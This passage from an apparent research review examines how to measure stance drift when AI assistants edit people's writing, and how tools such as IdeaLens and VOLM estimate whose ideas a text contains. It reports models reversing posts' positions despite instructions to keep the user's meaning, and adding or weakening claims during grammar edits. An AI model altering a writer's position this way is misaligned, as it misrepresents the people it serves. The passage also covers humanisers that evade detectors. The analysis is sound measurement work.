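To measure a tilt, the evaluator gives each source draft a stance score x between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), gives the assisted version a score y on the same scale, and takes the difference:

β = y − x

One text's β means little because stance scores are noisy, so the evaluator averages over many texts. The sample should contain equal numbers of texts for and against, or an assistant that exaggerates every writer's opinion may look biased towards the larger side. The invented figures below show three patterns the bus lane letters might follow.

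| Pattern | Average change, letters for | Average change, letters against | Average of the two | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt towards the lane | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Both sides exaggerated | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.10 |
| Both sides softened | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.10 |

Only the first pattern is a tilt. The other two also distort what people wrote, but they don't favour either side, and an evaluator who reported only the overall average would miss them.

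An assistant's output varies from run to run and with the wording of the request, so a good study has it edit each text several times under several prompts. The results for one text then resemble each other. A mixed-effects model, which is a regression that allows for such groups of related measurements, can account for this:

βᵢⱼₖ = b₀ + b₁sᵢ + uᵢ + vⱼ + eᵢⱼₖ

Here i is the text, j the prompt and k the run. If sᵢ is +½ for texts in favour and −½ for texts against, b₀ is the tilt and b₁ is the difference in the last column of the table. If the evaluator coded sᵢ as 1 and 0 instead, b₀ would be the average change in the texts against rather than the tilt. The term uᵢ accounts for differences in edits between texts, vⱼ accounts for differences between prompts, and eᵢⱼₖ is the remaining noise.

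Ignoring the grouping makes results look more certain than they are. Running three prompts five times each on 400 texts produces 6,000 edits, but there are still only 400 texts. If all fifteen edits of a text moved its score equally, treating them as independent would make the margin of error nearly four times too small. The model can't fully correct for grouping by prompt, because three prompts provide little information about all the other ways people ask for help.

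The ends of the scale can also create a false tilt. A letter that starts at 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, while one that starts at 0.25 can fall by 0.25. If the supporters' letters start closer to 1 than the opponents' do to 0, an assistant that exaggerates both sides equally will seem to favour the opponents. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose letters that start equally far from the middle, or analyse the log-odds, log(x / (1 − x)), which have no upper or lower limit.

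As with the claim extractor, the evaluator should also score some harmless paraphrases to see how much rewording alone moves the average. Detecting a tilt much smaller than the spread of individual changes takes a large sample.

### Social media posts on thirteen topics

Tsirtsis and colleagues applied this approach to nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families. They had the models improve human-written Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism, atheism and Donald Trump, and turn single-sentence arguments on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty, into posts. Abortion appears in both sets, for a total of thirteen topics. In the system prompt, they told the models to keep "the user's voice and meaning". They requested improvements in three ways, asking for a better post, a more polished one, or a "more engaging" one, and each model answered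 each request five times.

To score stance, the team used five embedding models. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of human-written texts in favour and did the same for texts against. A new text's score depends on which average its embedding is closer to:

score = exp(c₁/T) / (exp(c₁/T) + exp(c₀/T))

Here c₁ is the text's cosine similarity to the average text in favour, c₀ is its similarity to the average text against, and T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference. The final score averages the scores from the five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. It classified between 82% (feminism) and 93% (cloning) of the human texts correctly, depending on the topic.

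For the main analysis of posts, the team used up to 200 from each side of each topic, chosen from those the classifiers had labelled correctly. They excluded any edit that the classifiers placed on the opposite side, reasoning that a user would be unlikely to publish it. In the remaining edits, Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, shifted posts in favour of five of the six Twitter topics and against atheism. The 95% credible intervals, which contain the true average shift with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, excluded zero for all six. The other models and the argument task gave broadly similar results, although some combinations of model and topic showed no clear tilt. The University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that the edits shifted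 text towards, and atheism and the death penalty among those they shifted it away from.

The main analysis left out the most worrying edits, those that seem to have changed the text's position. Tsirtsis and colleagues counted them separately. The table gives the share of texts whose position was reversed after Gemma 3 12B or OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6-luna edited them.

| Topic | Gemma, for to against | Gemma, against to for | GPT-5.6-luna, for to against | GPT-5.6-luna, against to for |
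|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Most of these changes go overwhelmingly in one direction. GPT-5.6-luna switched fewer texts from one side to the other than Gemma did on almost every topic, but it still turned about a fifth of the arguments against gun control into posts that the classifiers labelled as supporting it. On atheism, its changes leaned slightly in the opposite direction to Gemma's, so the shift against atheism may not occur with every model.

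Some of these reversals are obvious. One post asked whether the country was "so desperate" as to consider "a 60+ woman as president", and Qwen3-32B turned it into praise for the resilience and wisdom of such a candidate. Another mocked a warning about melting ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral rewrote it as a serious warning ending with "#ClimateAction". But nobody checked all the reversals by hand, and the reversal rate is highest for feminism, where the classifiers were least accurate.

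The team also tested whether a model's edits lean towards its own stated opinions. They asked each model to write a statement about each topic, scored the statement, and compared the score with the tilt in the model's edits. The correlation was r = .41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in tilt. Atheism was an exception, because the models wrote positively about it but tended to push posts against it. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore a poor substitute for testing its edits.

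To check the measurement, the team had Gemma edit the posts under seven system prompts, ranging from strong support for conservative views to strong support for liberal ones. As expected, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the prompts became more conservative, and more liberal prompts raised the scores for Clinton and lowered those for Trump. The score clearly responds to political opinion, but it may also respond to other changes the assistant makes.

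### Whether livelier wording looks like a stronger opinion

The stance score measures how confidently the classifiers place a text on one side, not how strongly its writer holds the opinion. A mild but plain statement of support can score near 1, much higher than a passionate but ironic one. One feminist wrote sarcastically that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". Llama changed this to a claim that advocating for equality made the writer "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.704 to 0.965. Both versions are plainly feminist. Much of the increase may come from removing the irony, which made the post easier to classify.

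A small change in an embedding can also cause a large change in the score. Suppose T is 0.05 and a post's similarities to the two averages are 0.62 and 0.58. Its score is 0.69. If a more enthusiastic version widens the gap between the similarities from 0.04 to 0.10, the score rises to 0.88.

Tone is a particular problem because it often goes together with stance. If most supporters of a cause write warmly about it, a classifier may treat warmth as evidence of support. But tone and stance can differ. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which sounds negative but supports the policy.

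A general habit of making posts warmer could explain much of the pattern that Tsirtsis and colleagues found. Gemma's main tilt favoured both Trump and Clinton, which fits a habit of making everything more positive better than it fits a political preference. The two exceptions, atheism and the death penalty, may fit too. Posts against atheism are often grateful or devout, and arguments against the death penalty often appeal to mercy, so a warmer post on either topic may resemble posts opposing it. In one example, Gemma edited an already devout post about Jesus freeing people by his death. The edit added gratitude and the phrase "powerful reminder", and the post's score on atheism fell from 0.165 to 0.052, although both versions express the same faith. This explanation is a conjecture, since the study didn't measure tone separately.

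Even if a bias towards positive language explains the tilt, the tilt isn't just a measurement error. *CLEAR* points out that such a bias could turn an argument against something into one in favour. The rewritten post about the older candidate is more cheerful and also takes the opposite side. An assistant that always replaces complaint with encouragement will change what critics say more than what supporters say, whatever its political leaning.

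Replacing the classifiers with an LLM judge would not solve the problem by itself. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* (2024) found that language models can rely too much on sentiment when judging stance, and that the models that relied on it more were usually less accurate. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that rewording a text without changing its meaning could change models' political stance judgements, though negating the text changed them more.

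Human readers have similar difficulties. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 people in Britain write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another version based on the person's rating of the issue, their bullet points or their full paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.5 points clearer than their own paragraphs did.

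The more extreme a writer seemed, the more confident (r = 0.60) and clear (r = 0.52) they seemed. When the team chose among several AI drafts to keep the apparent stance close to the writer's own, the added extremity fell by 54.6%, but the gains in confidence and clarity also fell by about 27%. A plain instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

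Röttger and colleagues found that people can perceive a stronger opinion in AI-assisted text, so the effect appears in human judgments as well as in embeddings. They did not find that AI favours one side. Making everyone seem more extreme is the second pattern in the table of bus lane letters, and it produces no overall tilt if it affects both sides equally. To find out whether a stronger impression comes from a changed claim, an evaluator should ask readers what the writer wants done, separately from how strongly the writer seems to want it.

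An evaluator can estimate the effect of tone by having people rewrite some of the source texts in livelier language without changing any claim. Other people should check each rewrite with the two-way entailment test. If these rewrites move the average score by 0.04 and the assistant's edits move it by 0.10, tone could account for two-fifths of the apparent tilt. The evaluator should also apply the claim-by-claim comparison to a random sample of the assistant's edits, and to those with the largest changes in score, to see how many strengthen, weaken or reverse a claim.

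### Comparing the assistant with the writer's own revision

Even a real change in stance may be an ordinary part of revision. People who polish their own posts may also make their opinions plainer. The study of posts has no human revisions for comparison, so it can't show how much of the tilt is specific to AI.

Abdulhai and colleagues used student essays on self-driving cars from ArgRewrite-v2, a dataset from before ChatGPT in which 86 university students revised their first drafts in response to an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. Each student's second draft shows how the writer responded to the comments without AI, so it is a counterfactual for the models' revisions.

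This comparison also simplifies the measurement. If x is the stance score of the first draft, the assistant's extra effect is the change it made minus the change the student made:

(y_AI − x) − (y_student − x) = y_AI − y_student

Subtracting one revision's change in score from the other's cancels out the first draft's score, along with any change that the expert's comments would have produced either way. The same subtraction works for other measures, such as the number of hedges. It doesn't work for distances between embeddings, because two revisions can be equally far from the draft in opposite directions.

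The models made five types of edit: general revision, "minimal" edits, grammar corrections, completion, and expansion. The labels don't always match the instructions. For "minimal" edits, the models were told to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which permits far more than light corrections. For completion, they were told that the draft was only a first paragraph and asked to write the rest. Only the general revision closely resembles what the students did, so it is the fairest comparison.

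Abdulhai and colleagues computed an embedding of each draft and revision and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them further, mostly in the same direction, and into an area with no human essays. All three models did this, and the team concluded that LLMs push different people's arguments towards a shared way of thinking.

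Other measures also changed far more in the models' revisions than in the students'. In the general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, while the students changed most parts of speech by less than 5%. The models used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones. Claude Haiku changed vocabulary the least of the models, but still clearly more than the students did.

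The grammar edits moved the embeddings much less when the models didn't see the expert's comments. Measured with a Google embedding model, the average shift was between 0.010 and 0.013 without comments, but 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini with comments. The comments were a page of advice on evidence and reasoning, which conflicts with an instruction to revise for grammar, and the models may have followed some of that advice. The larger shifts therefore overstate how far the embeddings move when someone just asks for a grammar check.

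### How much of an embedding shift is style

The shared direction of the models' revisions doesn't show that they changed the essays' content in the same way. All three models made the essays less personal and more heavily descriptive, and an embedding that responds to such changes would move every essay the same way even if the claims stayed the same. A two-dimensional plot can make this problem worse. Abdulhai and colleagues used principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the essays differ most, and a large, uniform change of style may well be one of them.

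*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested whether a small general-purpose embedding model is more sensitive to changes in wording or in facts. Each of 8,327 test cases had an original text, a rewrite in a different style with the same facts, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium". The model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases. The near-copies had an average similarity to the original of 0.992, compared with 0.827 for the faithful rewrites.

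The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, so length accounts for part of the gap. But even among the quarter of rewrites that grew least, the near-copies were closer on average. Adeola also trained the model to favour the faithful rewrites, and the share of cases in which it did so rose from 0.42% to 29.37%. Larger embedding models might do better.

Other studies suggest that embeddings can respond to the typical style of AI text in particular. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) found that some embedding-based search systems, depending on their training, rank LLM-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. According to *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025), style affects how widely a set of embeddings spreads out. The AI essays in the study of whether money leads to happiness could therefore have clustered tightly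 because their prose was similar, as well as their ideas.

The poor results of general-purpose embeddings on *STEB* don't contradict this. An embedding model may fail to distinguish two people who both write casually about football, yet an essay's embedding may still shift noticeably when an LLM replaces half its words.

Human revision is a useful baseline for how far editing usually moves a text's embedding, but a short distance doesn't mean that the content stayed the same. One student's first draft weighed both sides of self-driving cars and ended by saying that the writer was wary of them and wouldn't buy one. The revision added a thesis that society should not popularise self-driving cars, and new arguments about lost jobs and inattentive passengers. This changed the content substantially, but the embedding may have moved only a little because most of the original sentences remained.

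GPT-5-mini's general revision of the same draft went in a different direction. It kept the student's refusal to buy a car but added that the student supported the "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. The student had not said this, and went on to argue against the cars. The expert's comments may have asked for a clearer position, but they are unlikely to have asked for this one.

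The objection about embeddings doesn't apply to examples like this, or to the grammar edit in which Claude Haiku reversed a student's reason, because a reader can compare the conclusions directly. GPT-5-mini's grammar edit of the wary student's essay also weakened a claim. The student had written that self-driving cars "would be electric" and save money. The edited version said that they could save money "if" they were electric.

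These examples show that the models sometimes change a writer's position, even when told to correct grammar. The study doesn't report a count of these changes, so we can't tell how often they happen or whether most favour self-driving cars, as Abdulhai and colleagues suggest. To find out, people could label the conclusion of each first draft, student revision and AI revision without knowing which is which. With only 86 essays per model and type of edit, this would take a few days at most.

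### Neutral essays and peer reviews

The happiness study used an LLM judge's labels, without embeddings, to measure the 68.9% rise in neutral essays among heavy LLM users. The increase is relative, so if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be.

The increase avoids the objection about embeddings, though a judge could still mistake balanced-sounding prose for a neutral position. The comparison between groups is a bigger problem. Abdulhai and colleagues assigned access at random, but then sorted the 55 people with access by how they had used the LLM. The 28 light users said it had generated less than 40% of their text, and their chat logs supported this. They included 12 people who refused to have the LLM generate any of their essay. The other 27 were heavy users. Sorting people before analysing the results prevented the team from choosing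 a cut-off to suit those results, but it didn't make the two groups alike.

An invented example shows how sorting alone could produce a large difference. Suppose 40% of people in each group have no firm opinion about money and will write a neutral essay with or without AI, while the rest will always take a side. The group with access has 22 undecided people and 33 decided ones. If 16 of the undecided and 11 of the decided rely heavily on the LLM, 59% of heavy users' essays will be neutral, compared with 40% in the group without access. This is a relative increase of 48%, even though the LLM changed no one's position.

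Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, because people were assigned to the groups at random. In the invented example, this comparison would correctly show no difference. But it would dilute any real effect, since about half of those with access barely used the LLM for writing. Randomised studies using assistants deliberately set up to favour one opinion can give a clearer answer.

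An apparent tilt may also come from what participants asked the LLM to write. In one chat log, a heavy user asked for an introduction arguing that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The LLM wrote the paragraphs, but the balanced position came from the participant. An evaluator could read all 27 logs and note who first proposed each essay's position, which would help separate a tilt introduced by the LLM from a position the participant requested.

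Differences in how people used the AI may explain why the heavy users' essays were neutral while Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes people sound more extreme. In the Röttger study, every AI version started from an opinion the writer had already given, whereas the heavy users could start by asking the LLM for ideas. An assistant may well exaggerate an opinion it is given but offer a balanced overview when it isn't given one. Testing this would require giving the same assistant both kinds of request.

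To study professional writing, Abdulhai and colleagues examined peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review Pangram classified as human-written and one it classified as LLM-generated. The LLM-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. The difference is 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, although the study's abstract reports it as a full point.

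The larger differences were in what the reviews discussed. LLM-generated reviews were 32% less likely to list clarity as a strength and 58% less likely to list it as a weakness. They were 136% more likely to praise reproducibility, although few reviews of either kind mentioned it.

Comparing two reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that reviewers who used an LLM got better papers. But reviewers chose whether to use one. Those who did may have been busier, less expert or more lenient, and might have given higher scores anyway. The 0.3-point difference in scores doesn't depend on how anyone measures style, because scores can be compared without an embedding or a judge. An LLM judge sorted each review's main points into categories, so the results on what reviewers praised and criticized depend on its classifications.

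The reviews also have no source drafts. Some reviewers may have used an LLM only to write up their own criticisms, like the reviewer in Sharma and colleagues' example. The ICLR comparison can therefore show that the two kinds of review differ in content, but not that an LLM changed what any reviewer meant to say.

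## Judging whose ideas a finished text contains

The ICLR reviews came without source drafts, as do most of the texts that editors, teachers and readers receive. The finished text still gives some evidence of whose ideas it contains, because language models tend to come up with different ideas from people. Two methods use that evidence. IdeaLens, which Rajendhran and colleagues published in October 2026, is a trained classifier. VOLM (Value Over Language Model), which Sharma and colleagues published in August 2026, estimates how much of a text's content a model would not have produced if given only the task.

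### Why detectors of AI prose answer a different question

Pangram 4 estimates what shares of a text are AI-written, AI-assisted and human-written. EditLens, an open detector, estimates how much an AI has edited a text. Both base their estimates on the wording. In one collection of student essays, Pangram 4 classified 54.6% as AI after an LLM had made only minor corrections, and 94.3% after an LLM had rewritten them while keeping the content. Those results could help a teacher who forbids AI wording, but they don't show whether the students thought of the arguments.

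Many older detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. In *Decoupling Content and Expression*, Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025) point out that unusual wording and unusual content both make a text less predictable, so these detectors can't distinguish the two. They divided texts into four types by whether the content and the expression each came from a person or an AI, and built a benchmark called HART with equal numbers of each type.

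Bao and colleagues report their results as AUROC, another name for the AUC used to test style embeddings. In this case, it is the probability that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human text. Suppose three AI texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.1. The AI text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. On the task of separating AI content from human content regardless of wording, a standard measure of predictability reached only 0.473, no better than guessing, and the best existing detectors reached 0.711. They then had an LLM restate each text in simple language and ran a detector on both the original and the restatement, which raised the AUROC to 0.855.

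HART's category for AI content with human expression is a weak test of whether a detector can find AI ideas in human prose. Its texts are AI drafts revised to sound more human, and *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) notes that models and software tools did some of the revising. Some of the "human" expression is therefore machine-written. A better test would use prose that people wrote themselves.

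### How IdeaLens learns from outlines

Nobody has a large collection of texts with reliable labels for who thought of the ideas. Rajendhran and colleagues worked around this by taking labels for prose and removing the prose:

1. They collected about a million English web documents of at least 500 words that Pangram had labelled as entirely human or entirely AI. They assumed that the ideas in such a document usually come from the same source as the words, and left out documents with mixed labels.
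2. A language model turned each document into an outline. Each item has a discourse role, such as "Evidence", "Rebuttal" or "Recommendation", and a short description of its content. Nonfiction has 42 possible roles.
3. Another model paraphrased the outline without access to the document, to remove any wording that the first model had copied.
4. They trained an open model with 30 billion parameters to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline.
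5. They set the cut-off so that the model would flag 1% of a separate set of 80,000 human documents as AI.

The outline of a column about the Mill Street bus lane might include the item "Recommendation: the city should test a bus lane for one year." The outline leaves out the rider's contractions and short sentences, so the model has to predict the label mainly from what the column proposes and how it argues. IdeaLens needs only the outline to judge a new text, not the paraphrasing step.

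Pangram 4 classified 8.5% of the outline text from human documents as human before paraphrasing and only 0.3% after. But its scores for the paraphrased outlines still separated human from AI documents with an AUROC of 0.733. Those scores may reflect wording that survived the paraphrasing, or they may also depend slightly on the ideas.

ProseLens, the control, has the same underlying model, training documents and labels as IdeaLens, but its input is the original text instead of an outline. Any difference in how the two behave must therefore come from the outline. The table shows how often each detector's verdict matched the source of the ideas, averaged over the available tests.

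| Ideas | Prose | IdeaLens | ProseLens | Pangram 4 | EditLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| AI | AI | 91.1% | 98.9% | 97.3% | 81.8% |
| Human | AI | 94.7% | 50.7% | 43.8% | 72.1% |
| AI | Human | 68.0% | 0% | 8.0% | 0% |

ProseLens and Pangram do better than IdeaLens when the ideas and prose share a source, but IdeaLens does much better when the sources differ. Each of the first three rows is an average over 12 to 19 tests, while the last row comes from a single test with 50 stories.

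The outline also helps with languages other than English, because the extractor can write an English outline of a text in any language. In 24 languages, IdeaLens flagged 95.3% of texts that an AI wrote from a one-line prompt and 0.7% of texts that the AI wrote from a person's full outline. Pangram's verdict can depend on the language. It flagged 51.3% of a sample of texts written from people's outlines, but 97.0% of the same texts after a model translated them into English.

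### How much of the plan has to come from a person

Rajendhran and colleagues built a test called IdeaShift to measure how IdeaLens's results change as a person supplies more of the content. They took 237 human-written documents and had models write new versions from six prompts, each revealing more of the original than the last. The models wrote all the prose in these versions. The table gives the share of original outline items with at least a loose match in the new version, and the share of new versions that each detector flagged as AI.

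| Level | What the prompt contained | Items matched | IdeaLens | Pangram 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Type of document and subject | 30.1% | 94.9% | 100% |
| 1 | Also genre, audience and tone | 45.0% | 91.1% | 100% |
| 2 | Also the central themes | 83.1% | 86.1% | 100% |
| 3 | Also the order of the discourse roles | 83.5% | 78.9% | 99.6% |
| 4 | The themes and full outline | 98.2% | 23.6% | 98.3% |
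| 5 | The full outline, with an instruction to add nothing | 99.0% | 6.8% | 92.4% |

When the outlines came from AI-written documents, IdeaLens flagged at least 96.6% of the new versions at every level, so longer prompts alone don't explain the fall.

Most of the fall came at level 4, when the prompt first included the specific points. At level 2, the person had already supplied the themes, and most of the original items had a loose match in the result, but IdeaLens flagged 86.1%. In effect, it attributes the ideas to whoever supplied the details. Someone who gives a chatbot a thesis and asks it to find the supporting arguments would usually get an AI verdict. Whether that verdict is fair depends on whether the evaluator takes "ideas" to mean only the thesis or each argument as well.

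The distinction matters for the peer reviewer in Sharma and colleagues' example, who found the flaws herself and had an LLM write them up. In a separate dataset, models wrote reviews from human reviewers' notes. IdeaLens gave these reviews an average AI probability of 68.5%, much closer to reviews written by AI from the paper alone (77.1%) than to human reviews that AI had polished (4.1%). The notes may have contained little detail, in which case the model did supply much of the content. But a review written from a few short notes could easily get a high AI score even if those notes contained the decisive criticism.

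### People writing from an AI's plan

TwiceTold tests the reverse case. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 50 short stories, and 17 computer science students and faculty wrote their own versions from outlines, without seeing the originals. They wrote in person to reduce the chance that anyone used AI. IdeaLens flagged 34 of the 50 human-written stories (68%; 95% confidence interval, 54% to 79%). Pangram 4 flagged four, and ProseLens flagged none.

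IdeaLens classified 99.9% of 1,345 ordinary human stories as human, so the AI's plan, rather than fiction in general, seems to have led it to flag the writers' stories. The writers also added ideas. Their stories averaged 837 words, compared with 502 for the originals, and about a fifth of the items in the new outlines had no basis in the AI's plan. Of the 16 stories that IdeaLens classified as human, 12 had fantasy or speculative elements, and writers tended to add events and details about the story's world in such stories.

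Part of the signal came from names, which are content but hardly ideas. The AI's outlines often used names such as "Mara" and, for towns, "Bellweather". When Rajendhran and colleagues replaced the character and place names, the average AI probability fell from 79.8% to 69.4%.

The outline step is essential. When the team gave IdeaLens the full stories instead of outlines, it flagged only three, perhaps because the full text contained more of the writers' added details. The test is also an unusually clear case, because the writers had instructions to follow the plan closely. A columnist who takes two arguments from a chatbot and thinks of three others would be harder to classify, and no yes-or-no answer would be correct.

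### What the outline's structure contributes

Rajendhran and colleagues removed some of the information from IdeaLens's input to find out whether it relies on the order and function of a text's parts or on their content. The AUROC was 0.995 with both roles and content, 0.993 with the roles removed, and 0.993 with the items shuffled. It fell to 0.601 with only the roles, such as "Claim, Evidence, Rebuttal".

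The sequence of roles still carries a good deal of information about where ideas come from. When the team trained a smaller model on roles alone, it reached 0.913. IdeaLens doesn't need most of that information when the content is available. It learned from inputs that always contained content, so its training did little to encourage full use of the roles, and a list of roles alone looks unlike anything in that training.

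Even an AUROC of 0.913 would be too low for judging individual texts. At a cut-off that flagged 1.5% of human documents, the model trained on roles caught only 39% of AI documents. With full outlines, a model of the same type caught 87.5% at a false alarm rate of 2%. AUROC averages over all cut-offs, so it can be high even if a detector misses most AI texts at the strict cut-offs that an accusation would require.

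These roles are also simpler than an argument graph. They show that a text contains a rebuttal, but not which claim the rebuttal attacks. This experiment doesn't test whether a graph of support and attack links would be a stronger or weaker signal. The AUROCs measure agreement with Pangram's labels on web documents, not with a known record of who had the ideas.

The team compared outline items that IdeaLens scored as human with those it scored as AI to see which content affected the scores. The AI items often included details that could apply to anything, such as "premium audio fidelity" in a speaker review, made claims that went beyond the evidence, and left out drawbacks. The human items more often cited sources that a reader could look up or mentioned a specific drawback, such as a battery hatch that can't open when the camera is on a tripod. Of 79 such features, 64 differed in the expected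 direction on new documents. The features describe how IdeaLens assigns scores, so they aren't independent evidence of how people and models think.

Some kinds of content drift could raise an AI score for this reason. In the bus letter, for example, the assistant played down the harm to shop owners. In a text long enough for IdeaLens, a series of such edits might make the ideas look more like a model's. But an enthusiastic human writer who never thought about parking would leave out that harm, so the score wouldn't show that an assistant had played it down.

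### Paraphrases, humanisers and newer models

A detector of ideas should give the same result when only the wording changes. IdeaLens mostly does when AI rewords human ideas. On OpAI-Bench, a collection of human drafts that models edited eight times in succession, IdeaLens flagged no more than 0.6% of the texts at any stage, while Pangram 4 flagged 48.5% after the last edit. IdeaLens did worse on peer reviews that AI had polished, flagging about 12% in one collection.

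IdeaLens is less reliable when someone rewords AI-generated text to avoid detection. After the paraphrasing model DIPPER had reworded AI-written student essays, IdeaLens caught 77.6% of them, compared with 95.1% for Pangram 4 and 97.1% for ProseLens. StealthGPT, a "humaniser" that rewrites AI text to make it look human-written, had a larger effect on another collection. It cut IdeaLens's detection rate from 90.3% to 57.9%, while Pangram's fell only from 99.8% to 94.2%.

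Rajendhran and colleagues suspect that some of these tools change the content as well as the style. Their evidence is good for one type of automatic paraphrase, where the texts that IdeaLens still caught had kept 84% of their outline items and those it missed had kept only 34%. The explanation works less well for StealthGPT, where the figures were 44% and 37%. It also only partly excuses IdeaLens's misses, because new ideas supplied by a machine still don't come from a person.

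When invisible spaces were inserted into 1,500 AI texts, ProseLens caught none of them, but IdeaLens caught 86.4% because the outline extractor ignores such characters. Across seven collections, attacks and humanisers lowered the detection rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points for IdeaLens, 4.9 for Pangram 4 and 10.6 for ProseLens.

A larger problem is that IdeaLens misses many stories by newer models. It detected 97.0% of stories by five older models, but only 78.5% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, 62.8% by GPT-6 Astra and about 51% each by Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Pangram 4 detected at least 99.2% of each model's stories. Either the newer models' ideas are more like people's, or they differ from people's in ways that IdeaLens's training data didn't cover. In both cases, a "human" verdict from IdeaLens on a recent text is much weaker evidence than the results for older models suggest.

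Verdicts can also vary because the extractor doesn't write the same outline each time. Over five extractions, the verdict stayed the same for 94% of randomly chosen documents from outside the training collection, but for only 52.5% of documents near the cut-off. An evaluator with a borderline score should repeat the extraction and report the range. Druckenmiller's op-ed scored far enough from the cut-off that its verdict would probably not change.

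### How VOLM measures what a model would not have written

VOLM needs no training data or labels. Its name comes from a baseball statistic that compares a player with an easily available replacement. In VOLM, the replacement is a text that a language model writes from the task description alone. Sharma and colleagues measure how much of a document's content they must remove before the rest is no more surprising than that text.

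The method needs the document D, a task description T, such as a headline, and a language model M:

1. M writes a reference text from T alone, about as long as D.
2. M extracts a list of K facts from D and another from the reference.
3. M writes a new text from T and the facts in D, and another from T and the facts in the reference. Each has to be within 10% of the length of D.
4. M scores each new text by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), given T but not the facts.
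5. A statistical test checks whether the scores for D tend to be lower, which means that its facts are more surprising. If they are, the procedure removes a fact from each list and repeats steps 3 to 5.
6. The procedure stops when the test no longer finds a difference. If i* of the K facts remain, the score is 1 − i*/K.

For a new text with n tokens w₁ to wₙ, the score in step 4 is:

s = (1/n) × Σ log P(wⱼ | T, w₁, …, wⱼ₋₁)

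This is the negative of the average surprisal. Because M writes every text that it scores, a human writer's unusual style should have little effect. Extraction and writing both vary from run to run, so the team runs eight extractions and generates eight new texts from each. The test then compares the 64 scores for D with 64 for the reference. The team runs it only when 100%, 90%, 80% and so on of the facts remain.

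For example, one extraction listed ten facts from a news article about the arrest of six Venezuelan military and police officials. The procedure first removed Michelle Bachelet's call for the release of peaceful protesters, then the names of two detainees and the places where police had arrested them. It stopped when three facts remained: the arrests, President Maduro's denial that he held political prisoners, and his accusation that the opposition was stirring up violence. The first was already in the headline, and a model could easily guess the other two. The score was 1 − 3/10, or 0.7.

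M was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Across 100 news articles, the median score was 0.7 for those written by people and 0.0 for those M wrote from the same headlines. The means were 0.673 and 0.071.

Those figures come from greedy deletion, which tries removing each remaining fact and chooses the one whose removal makes the text least surprising. With ten facts, this can mean testing 55 lists for each extraction of the document. A version that needs less computation always removes the last fact in the list. The two versions are not interchangeable for judging a single text. They agreed only weakly on how to rank the human articles (a rank correlation of 0.265), and the faster one gave the Venezuelan article 1.0 instead of 0.7.

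The score also depends on the number of repetitions, because more repetitions let the test detect smaller differences, and the procedure may then remove more facts before it stops. A fuller task description should have the opposite effect, because the reference text will contain more of the same information. An evaluator should fix both before looking at the document and compare only scores produced with the same settings.

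### Why the way facts are extracted matters

Sharma and colleagues tested whether VOLM gives human content a high score after AI has reworded it. They had Llama either reduce the articles to bullet points and expand them again, or translate them into German or Korean and back. When they used greedy deletion on each collection as a whole, the originals, the bullet-point versions and the German versions scored 1.0, and the Korean versions scored 0.9.

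Ideally, AI articles from other sources would score close to zero, but articles by Qwen 3 8B, another small model, scored 0.5, and Llama's own articles scored 0.6 after DIPPER paraphrased them. Neither collection contained a person's ideas. An evaluator rarely knows which model a writer used, so a middling score could reflect either some human contribution or the use of a different model.

Leftover style seems to cause part of this. In the simplest version of VOLM, M shortens the document instead of listing its facts. One AI article described a song's "melancholic melody and heartfelt lyrics", which DIPPER changed to "mournful melody and sincere lyrics". Each phrase remained after both shortening and rewriting, so the two texts got different scores although they made the same point.

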